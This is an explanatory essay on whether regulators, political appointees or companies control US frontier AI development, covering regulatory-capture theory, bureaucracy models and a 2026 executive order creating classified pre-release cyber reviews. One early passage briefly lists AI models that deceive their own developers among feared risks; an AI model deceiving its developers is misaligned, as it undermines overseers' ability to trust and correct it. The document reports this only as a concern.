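# Whether Regulators and Civil Servants Are Capturing Control of Frontier AI Development

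## What would it mean for officials to capture frontier AI development?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a handful of companies make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States and estimated that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These firms include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with DeepSeek in China.

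Governments care about these models because of the harm they might do. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention large cyber attacks, help with biological weapons and models that deceive their own developers. They concede that people disagree about how to measure such risks and when to expect them, so whoever decides that a model is too dangerous to release has a lot of room for judgement, and it matters a good deal who that is.

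Until recently, companies in the United States mostly decided for themselves when to release their AI models. In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models and asked OpenAI to release another in stages, as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, calls this de facto licensing, because companies wait for official approval although no law requires it. Some critics conclude that officials are taking over the technology. Others think that the companies control the officials, or that the president's own people are in charge and the permanent bureaucracy has little role.

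### Which officials?

"Officials" include career civil servants and political appointees, who answer to different bosses and keep their jobs on different terms. The government hires career civil servants on merit, and they stay when administrations change. A scientist who tests models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body inside the US Commerce Department, would normally be a career civil servant. Political appointees are chosen by the president or a minister and normally leave when that person does. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is an appointee, and so are most senior White House staff.

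Independent regulators are agencies that Congress placed at some distance from the president, usually under a commission whose members serve fixed terms. One example is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. That distance has been shrinking. *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites several recent Supreme Court decisions that give the president broad power over the agencies. The United States has no independent regulator for frontier AI. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls on Congress to create an expert agency.

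Intelligence agencies differ from other agencies because they work in secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, has a mostly permanent staff under a director whom the president picks. A single decision about a model can involve several of these officials. NSA staff might run a classified test, a civil servant might write up the risk, a cabinet secretary might sign the letter, and the president might then overrule them all.

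### Two opposite things called capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry, through its own efforts, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. A columnist in The Alpena News (*Against AI regulatory capture*, 2026) gives the airlines as the model case. They won over the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that was supposed to oversee them, and in 40 years the board never approved a new airline for the main routes (a "trunk carrier"). Scholars have formal theories of when capture happens.

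People in the AI industry regularly accuse each other of regulatory capture. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen said that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", with compliance work so heavy that only firms with large legal teams could compete (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused a co-founder of Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quoted the charge but disagreed, judging that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their worries.

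But the same word now also does duty for officials who take control of an industry. When the clip service Grabien posted part of an interview in which Andreessen described "full government control" of AI, under the title *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, its editors completed the headline with "Government Regulatory Capture". This is a confusion worth clearing up, since evidence for one kind of capture is often evidence against the other. A company that talks officials out of a safety rule is capturing its regulator. Officials who make a company withdraw a product it wants to sell are doing the reverse. (A bargain in which officials shelter a few firms from competition in return for obedience would be some of each.)

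"Official control" is a clearer term for the reverse case, in which government officials have the power to decide, by law or by pressure, what a company may develop or release. Such control isn't necessarily capture. A food inspector can close a kitchen, for example, but that doesn't mean the health department has captured the catering industry. Control would amount to capture only if officials used it routinely and courts, legislatures and published rules did little to constrain them. Control over development also goes considerably further than control over release, because a company that must withhold a finished model can still decide how to train the next one.

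### Andreessen's account of the Biden White House

The idea that Washington meant to run AI through a few companies is known mostly because of Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. The two went to Washington in May 2024 to raise their concerns about AI policy and met, in Andreessen's words, "very senior people in the White House". He has described the meetings several times since.

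Andreessen gave an early version of this account in a July 2024 podcast explaining why he and Ben Horowitz had endorsed Donald Trump. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported his warning that Joe Biden's executive order on AI would create an "OPEC of AI", after the oil exporters' cartel. Andreessen also said officials had reminded him that the government once made whole areas of physics secret, and had told him it could do the same to mathematics. In November he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had advised against starting AI companies. He gave the best-known version on Bari Weiss's podcast in December 2024, saying officials expected AI to be "a game of two or three big companies", which they would "wrap" in a "government cocoon", protect from competition and dictate to. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reprinted the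 passage. In January 2025 he gave the New York Times a similar account, excerpted by Mind Matters in *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, in which officials said "There will be no start-ups."

The story consistently involves a small number of companies under close control and the precedent of secret physics, but its details vary. Andreessen called the physics remark "verbatim" in July, yet the wording he gave the Times six months later is different and more conditional, with officials ready to classify mathematics "if we need to". Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a milder July 2024 passage in which Horowitz complained that the White House thought it knew that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast, and an official who expects most start-ups to run out of money isn't announcing a plan to forbid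 them. The two investors may have mistaken a prediction for a threat, or Horowitz may just have been putting it politely.

There is little corroboration from outside the partnership. Sacks endorsed the story in March 2026 with the single word "True", but he was not describing a meeting of his own. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed it, telling Weiss, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing". Altman had sat in meetings with the administration and other AI companies but, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, had never heard such a plan. He is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI would presumably have been inside the cocoon. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that a talk he had with Andreessen "struck a very different tone", but did not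 say whether it was the same meeting. When Ezra Klein asked Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, about Andreessen's criticism in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* (2025), Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied the story. He defended a cautious approach, which Klein had summed up as voluntary apart from a request for safety data.

The Biden administration's public actions look much tamer than what Andreessen heard. In January 2024 the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advertised support for small AI businesses and a pilot program to give smaller companies computing power. Accounts differ on how firm Biden's executive order was. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) describes voluntary commitments, while Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*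 (2026) reports that the order instructed companies to test models and share the results before release. Neither version limits the market to two or three firms, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Andreessen also had a good deal at stake. His firm had invested in AI start-ups including xAI and Mistral. He had given at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, which also disclosed that he and his wife were early investors in the outlet. His account is fair evidence that some senior people expected a concentrated industry under close supervision, but weak evidence that they planned to create one. Even if he is right in every detail, the "very senior people in the White House" were almost certainly political appointees who left with Biden, so his account does little to support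 the theory that a permanent bureaucracy is taking control.

### The Competitive Enterprise Institute's argument

National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) objected on legal grounds that the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had no legislative authority and drew $10 million from a fund meant for upgrading government technology. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has since made the broadest version of the case. That case concerns the "administrative state", the agencies that make and enforce rules under powers delegated by Congress.

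AI safety researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues goals its designers did not intend. Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, sees a more imminent danger in "misalignment by design", the deliberate entanglement of government with private AI firms. He argues that federal agencies already shape the technology before anyone writes a rule, because they fund AI companies, buy from them and sometimes shield them from liability. In his account, subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships then favour a few dominant firms, because smaller ones can't handle the paperwork. He adds that the new bodies operate "without clear legislative authorization" and are hard to dismantle, and that a later administration inherits this system and can use it to enforce its own politics.

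The Competitive Enterprise Institute's two-part essay from the same year, *Misalignment by design*, goes further. Part one raises the concern that politicians want control of AI's infrastructure, and that AI will make it cheap for government to monitor and classify people. Part two describes "regulatory dark matter", which is the most useful idea here. The term covers grants, procurement terms and guidance that steer companies without appearing as formal regulation, so measuring official control by counting rules would miss all of them.

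Crews's argument does not fully show that officials now control frontier AI. His examples are a $42 billion broadband programme and the government's purchase of a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Both show federal money flowing into industry, but neither involves an official deciding what an AI model may do. Much of the rest is prediction. The plan he attacks at greatest length is OpenAI's own proposal for an industrial policy, so a company is inviting the state in rather than officials seizing control. The officials whom the essay names as drivers of new initiatives, Michael Kratsios and Russell Vought, are Trump appointees.

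Crews would leave AI risk to liability, contracts and private insurance. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of frontier regulation is to discover dangers before they become obvious. That would require someone in government to have access to what the companies know, which gives officials a starting point for gaining control.

### Four rival explanations

There are at least four ways to interpret the same events. Each leads to predictions about who signs decisions, who can reverse them and who benefits.

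| If this is true | Who signs | Who can reverse it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career officials are gaining control | Agency staff, or superiors who routinely approve what staff send up | Hardly anyone; decisions survive a new secretary or president | The agencies, in budget and remit, whichever party governs |
| The president and appointees are gaining control | Cabinet secretaries and White House staff, often after talks with chief executives | The same people, within days, when the president changes course | The president's priorities and allies; firms out of favour lose |
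| Companies control the officials | Officials, on terms close to what the companies proposed | The companies, by lobbying; rules they dislike lapse | The industry, or its largest members |
| Officials and large companies share control | Both, through agreements and voluntary accords | Neither side easily without the other | Large firms get shelter from rivals, officials get a say, and outsiders lose |

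Some people argue that career officials are the ones capturing control. In RealClearMarkets' *How the Deep State Hinders the Trump Economy* (2026), a commentator blames holdovers at the Department of Veterans Affairs for moving slowly on AI tools. Even if this is true, the power to obstruct a department's purchases is much weaker than the power to decide what Anthropic may release.

Reporting from June 2026 looks more like the appointee reading. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick personally discussed OpenAI's next model with Altman. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross clashing over who should lead. In March, Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser and co-author of the paper on frontier regulation, had already objected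 to the government branding Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can bar a firm from government work. On The Ringer's podcast episode *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), the host paraphrased Ball as calling the move a nearly tyrannical attack on private property.

The Revolving Door Project's profile of Andreessen offers some support for company control, reporting that a former White House official told Bloomberg that the chief lobbyist for Andreessen's firm can veto any AI proposal. The White House accord of September 2026 could support either company control or shared control. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish anyone, yet the president signed it too.

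Signatures are the weakest of these clues, because secretaries sign many documents that their staff wrote. Evidence about who benefits can also mislead. Altman told employees that the staged release was "not our preferred long term model", which counts against simple company control, but a firm can complain about a rule that hurts its rivals more. Reversals are the most informative clue, because if a restriction ends when one appointee changes his mind, the career staff were not holding it in place. Each of the four readings may also be right about a different agency, or about the same agency in different years.

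### Five tests of accountability

Who holds power over frontier AI development is a separate question from whether anyone can check that power. Five tests help answer the second question: whether a statute authorizes the power, the criteria are public, the official gives reasons, the person affected can appeal, and the decision-maker is independent of those who gain from the decision.

A restaurant inspector who finds spoiled meat and closes the kitchen is using a power that passes all five tests. A public health law authorises the closure, the food code is public, the inspector writes down each violation, the owner can ask for a hearing, and the inspector's salary is the same either way. Now suppose a town official calls the same owner, mentions that her licence is coming up for renewal, and suggests that she might want to delay opening her new terrace. She keeps it closed, even though his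 use of power fails every test. He cites no law or standard and gives no reason, there is no written decision to appeal against, and his brother-in-law owns the café across the square.

Writers who disagree about regulation criticize the government on similar grounds. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Ramzanali and Lenhart want more regulation, but they too complain that the government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries. An official can often find some old law to cite, so applying the statute test requires judging whether Congress meant that law to cover anything like the action in question.

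The other tests are also hard to apply to frontier AI. Companies replace their models within months, so an appeal that takes a year is worth little to the firm that wins it. "Those who gain" can include a rival company, or the official's own department if it wants the model. Secrecy is the hardest case, because a published test for dangerous cyber skills might teach attackers what to look for. That is a reason to classify some criteria, but not to withhold them from a judge with a security clearance.

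## When do agencies gain control over an industry, and when do they lose it?

For most of the twentieth century, economists tended to assume that governments regulated industries to correct market failures such as monopoly. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) credits a single 1971 article with ending that consensus. Scholars have since argued about how industries win over their regulators and whether agencies grow larger than the public would want. They based their theories on railways, trucks and government budgets, but the theories depend on factors that also matter for AI, such as the number of firms and who understands the technology.

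### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Only the state can lawfully compel people to do things, and he listed four ways an industry can use that power: to get money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or have the government enforce its prices.

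Cash subsidies are less attractive to an industry than they look, because new firms enter to share them. Stigler gave the example of the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to oil refiners as the quota, but they would have had to share it with anyone who opened a refinery. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

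Voters tolerate laws that favour an industry because each of them loses very little. Someone who pays a few extra dollars for petrol has no good reason to study import quotas, while a refiner with millions at stake does. The industry offers politicians votes and campaign money, and a legislator who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to back a rival. Industries with few firms find it easier to fund lobbying, since every firm gains from a favourable law whether or not it contributed, and in a crowded industry most firms will leave others to pay. Stigler thought that more concentrated industries could therefore spend more on getting legislation, though he offered this only as a plausible conjecture.

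Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, railways wanted states to limit the weight of trucks, which were taking their business. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one, which is hard to explain as concern for the roads. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to get licences earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

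The theory also doesn't explain well how regulation begins. Sam Peltzman, an economist writing in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, points out that industries fought the labour reforms of the 1930s and the safety and environmental rules of the 1970s. Once an agency exists, though, companies learn to deal with it and usually gain a prominent role in its work. A company's protests against a new review are therefore poor evidence about who will control that review in ten years. Some firms, however, ask for rules from the start. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) suggests that technology companies often want regulation because it reduces their legal uncertainty.

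Peltzman also describes how an agency lost control. In 1970 and 1971 he worked in the Nixon White House on a plan to reduce the Interstate Commerce Commission's control over railways and trucking. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, blocked it because nearly every member had truckers and a union branch in the district. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation was rising and the government was covering the losses of a bankrupt railway. The truckers still wanted their protection, but it had become too expensive for everyone else, and Ford demanded a deregulation bill within 18 months. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 list.

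Stigler knew that the state sometimes singles out an industry "to be used for alien purposes", which is close to what critics say is happening to AI companies. But he treated burdensome regulation as the exception and gave it little attention, so his theory explains control by companies much better than control by officials.

### What would prove capture?

Stigler thought that researchers should work out the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this is far too easy. Almost any rule helps somebody, so a researcher who goes looking for winners will find them. They ask for three pieces of evidence:

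- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Much famous evidence falls short of this. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one interested observer expected the commission to do. Andreessen's account of his White House meetings has the same weakness.

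Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe another poorly supported claim of industry capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which stood to gain from having fewer competitors. Moss and a co-author reviewed the historical record and found essentially no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted this decision.

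Capture also varies in strength. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely, and weak when the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. They also think that "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or removed, has become more common than the kind Stigler described, in which firms use rules to keep rivals out.

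Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent, a demanding standard that they concede may lead them to miss real cases. It is especially ill-suited to what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, where regulators sincerely come to see the world as the industry does, because nobody needs to have planned it. The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as a measure of it, but Congress has passed no statute on when a company may release a frontier model, so this measure is mostly unavailable for AI.

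Claims about official control should be tested the same way. Someone who believes that civil servants are taking over AI would need to explain what civil servants' proper role is, show that decisions have moved beyond it, and show that civil servants caused this. An increase in an agency's work is not enough evidence, because Congress or the president may have assigned it.

### Do agencies try to grow?

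The best-known theory of agencies that expand on their own initiative comes from the economist William Niskanen. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he assumed that officials try to maximise their agency's budget, because salary, reputation and power all tend to rise with it. Even an official who only wants to do good needs money to do it. He developed the idea in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. In his account, the agency has two advantages over the legislature. It alone knows what its work costs, and it can offer a full year's work for a single budget, which the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

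*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) sets out the model in two equations. If Q is the amount of work the agency does, such as the number of inspections, the most the legislature would pay for it is B = aQ - bQ², and its cost is C = cQ + dQ². Each extra inspection is therefore worth less than the one before and costs more.

If a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, the gap between value and cost is 80Q - 2Q². The public does best where this gap is widest, at 20 inspections. Those inspections are worth 1,600 and cost 800, for a net gain of 800.

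A budget-maximising agency would like to do 50 inspections, where its budget, B, peaks at 2,500. But 50 inspections would cost 3,500, and the agency has to deliver what it promises. So it expands until its budget only just covers its costs, where 100Q - Q² = 20Q + Q². At that point Q = 40, and the budget and cost are both 2,400. The agency does twice the efficient number of inspections, and the public gains nothing overall. An auditor would find no waste, because the agency carries out every inspection as cheaply as possible, but the last 20 inspections cost 1,600 and are worth only 800.

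Critics have attacked both the motive and the bargaining. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials care more about slack than about the total budget. Slack is the money left after the agency covers its costs, and officials can spend it on extra staff or favourite projects. With the same numbers, an agency that cared only about slack would do the efficient 20 inspections, charge the full 1,600 and keep 800. Niskanen later listed the pair among the critics who most influenced him. According to the study notes *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, by 1975 he had switched to a version in which officials maximise this discretionary part of the budget.

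The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy made a different objection in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He argued that senior officials get little out of a large budget that mostly passes through to contractors or benefit claimants. They would rather do interesting policy work in a small, prestigious unit close to ministers, and are happy to hand routine work to others. Dunleavy called this "bureau-shaping".

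Miller and Moe's own complaint is that Niskanen's legislature foolishly tells the agency the most it would pay and then pays it. In their version, a legislative committee pays a flat price per unit of work, and the result depends heavily on which side must reveal its terms first. If the committee reveals how much it would buy at each price, the agency can exploit this, and with these numbers it sets a price of 50 and sells 25 inspections. If the agency must first state how much it would do at each price, the committee can pick the efficient amount and pay only what it costs.

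| Arrangement | Inspections | Cost | Budget | Slack | Net gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive legislature, agency maximises budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Passive legislature, agency maximises slack | 20 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| Committee shows its hand first | 25 | 1,125 | 1,250 | 125 | 625 |
| Agency shows its hand first | 20 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The evidence only partly supports Niskanen. Miller and Moe cite several studies that found public agencies less efficient than other suppliers. But Niskanen explained the legislature's passivity by saying that committees want more of an agency's services than the legislature as a whole does, and research on congressional budgeting had mostly found appropriations committees to be frugal. In a later reassessment, Niskanen (1996) called his original framework clearly incomplete. By then it had helped to inspire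 privatisation in American states and in Margaret Thatcher's Britain.

The model is probably more useful as a warning about who holds the information than as a description of how agencies behave. Budgets are also a poor measure of an agency's power over AI. Inspections cost money, but telling a company to wait costs almost nothing, so officials could gain a great deal of control without a larger budget.

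### How legislatures keep agencies in check

A legislature can't watch everything its agencies do. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by holding hearings and examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give outsiders the means to notice problems and complain, then respond to the complaints. Fire alarm oversight takes legislators less time and effort, and a Congress that seems to be ignoring an agency may only be waiting for someone to object.

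Administrative procedures make those alarms possible. An American agency that wants to issue a rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators impose such procedures to control unelected officials. The delay lets Congress learn of a decision before it becomes hard to undo, and the right to comment lets affected groups raise the alarm. Moss and Carpenter contrast this with the view of Steven Croley, a legal scholar who thinks the same procedures make agencies more independent of Congress, because weaker groups and the press can also take part. Both accounts require outsiders to know what the agency is planning.

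Courts also check agencies, even though judges usually know less about the subject than the agency does. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. Judges can then ask whether the agency gave its real reasons and considered the whole record of evidence, without deciding whether it got the science right. In 2024 the Supreme Court went further and stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer.

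Presidents restrain agencies too, through the people they appoint. Moss and Carpenter describe a study in which Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed what regulators did at the federal mine safety agency, beyond the mining industry's influence.

Secrecy prevents most of these checks from working. Suppose an agency runs a classified test on a new model and tells the company that the model is too dangerous to release. Other companies and the public can't comment on a test they have never seen. The developer may not know the criteria, and it has good reason to keep quiet because it will need the same officials to approve its next model. If it sues, the judge has no public record to examine. That leaves police patrol oversight by the few legislators and inspectors with security clearances, who have to think to look. Officials can also avoid many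 of these checks without classifying anything, by pressuring a company in an informal phone call.

Secrecy can also give an agency the kind of power that the agency in Niskanen's model had because only its staff knew what the work cost. An agency with classified test results may be the only part of government that knows how dangerous an AI model is, and Congress would have to take the agency's word for it.

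### The approver's bias

Officials may hold back too many products even if they have no interest in power or bigger budgets. Suppose that releasing a model does harm H with probability p, and otherwise brings a benefit B (B now stands for the benefit of a release and not for a budget). Society should want the release when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

(1 - p)B > pH, or equivalently p < B / (B + H)

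If H = 1,000 and B = 10, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the agency counts only a tenth of the benefit, it behaves as if B were 1, and its threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It will therefore block every model with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, although society would be better off with all of them. For a model with a risk of 0.5%, the expected benefit is 9.95 and the expected harm is 5, so society loses a net benefit of 4.95 when the agency blocks it.

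An agency might well give more weight to the harm a model causes than to the benefits lost by blocking it. If officials approve a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, the victims can be identified and Congress will ask who approved the model. But if officials block a model that would have helped a laboratory find a drug sooner, the patients who lose out will never know. Economists usually make this argument about drug regulators.

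Companies have the opposite bias. A developer that gets the full benefit of a release but bears only a tenth of the harm behaves as if H were 100, and will release anything with a risk below about 9%. With these numbers, the developer's mistakes are much worse. Society loses at most about 9 when a model is wrongly blocked, but about 40 on average when a model with a 5% risk is released. So the approver's bias is a weak argument for leaving the decision to companies. It is a better argument for making officials give reasons, because they will find it harder to ignore the benefits of a release if they have to write them down.

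The calculation also oversimplifies the problem. Nobody can measure the risk of a new model to within a tenth of a percentage point, and experts disagree about the size of the harm by far more than a factor of ten. Some agencies and officials may have the opposite bias. An intelligence agency that wants to use a model itself, or an appointee whose president has promised an AI boom, may count the benefits in full and play down the harm.

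An approval system can favour large companies even when nobody has captured the regulator, as in the formal models of product approval that Moss and Carpenter cite. If officials cleared OpenAI's models faster than a start-up's, that alone would not show whether the regulator or the company controlled the other.

### What the theories predict for frontier AI

Frontier AI has few firms, its technology changes quickly, and the firms hold most of the expertise. Under Stigler's theory, five to ten companies should find it easy to organise, and they should end up with a review process that they can pass and newcomers can't. But he also noticed that it is hard to restrict only part of a market. If one state licensed junior executives, employers would recruit elsewhere. Similarly, customers can download Chinese models, so a licence to sell AI in the United States would protect its holders much better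 if the government also restricted foreign models. If Stigler is right, we should expect the large American developers to ask for both licensing and restrictions on foreign models.

On Peltzman's account, companies can be expected to resist a new review at first, then gain influence over it as they learn how it works. Fast-changing technology may slow this down, because what a company learns about one set of tests is less useful once officials replace those tests.

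Regulators depend on firms for expertise. Moss and Carpenter summarise the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that officials in a complex field may seem to favour industry even when they are honestly pursuing the public interest, because only industry has the information they need. In some cases, their only alternatives to relying on it would be to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts already see this information gap in AI policy. Agencies with their own scientists tend to be more independent, so official control over AI is likely to grow where the government can test models itself.

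Niskanen argues that officials gain power by knowing things their funders do not. Officials lack that advantage over Anthropic or OpenAI, which understand their own models better than any agency does, but they may well have it over Congress. His theory predicts a steadily wider remit, with more models under review and more staff to review them, whichever party is in power. Dunleavy's predicts a small, elite group close to the White House or the intelligence agencies, which keeps the interesting decisions and leaves routine testing to companies and contractors. A tiny budget would be evidence against Niskanen's theory, but it is what Dunleavy's predicts.

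Fast change also weakens fire alarms, because a company may replace a model before Congress can hold a hearing about it. This favours people who can act within days, usually appointees and the president rather than a commission following published procedures. The approver's bias should be strongest among officials who would be blamed for an attack but get no credit for a successful product. If these officials are holding models back, restrictions should loosen when someone who gets credit for economic growth, such as a president, overrules them.

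## How do US officials review frontier models before release?

No federal law requires an AI company to show a model to the government before releasing it. Officials review models under voluntary agreements with the companies, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and a framework that the White House completed that August but has not published.

### From Biden's order to Mythos

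Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained a very large model to tell the government and hand over the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some powers over industry for national defence. The requirement applied above a public threshold of 10^26 computing operations over the whole of training. Companies didn't need permission to release a model.

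In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, added agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*, these gave it access to major new models before and after release. The law firm McDermott recounts in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and three days later signed another telling agencies to remove barriers to American AI leadership. The revocation ended the reporting duty, but the voluntary agreements remained in place.

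The administration changed its mind after Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, in a programme called Project Glasswing. R&D World (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times what an earlier Anthropic model had found. Across all partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious "zero-days", flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Attackers with the same model could have used those flaws to break in.

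Within weeks, the National Cyber Director's office had held two meetings with companies and trade groups. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give it early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's priorities, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was "preparing to become a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, 15 months after Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints.

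Trump cancelled a May signing of the executive order on AI, then signed it on 2 June. The text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to design a review process within 60 days. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. The process has four steps.

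1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director decides whether a particular model is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.
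3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The last step looks a lot like Project Glasswing, so officials seem to have borrowed a practice that a company had already adopted voluntarily.

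An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days for review instead of 30. According to a tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026. A 90-day review would often have lasted longer than that gap, and even a full 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of it.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period runs until the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not until public release, as some press reports said. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, but the order sets no date for releasing it to everyone else. The order also doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. Just Security raises the possibility that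 a developer and the government might never release a model broadly. However, by early September OpenAI had broadly released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

The order also doesn't specify what happens if the reviewers find something alarming. Section 3 doesn't let officials extend the 30 days or block a release, so they would have to persuade the developer or find another law to use.

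Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway because he invoked no statute that would support it, and that the courts would have stopped him. But the clause covers only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models.

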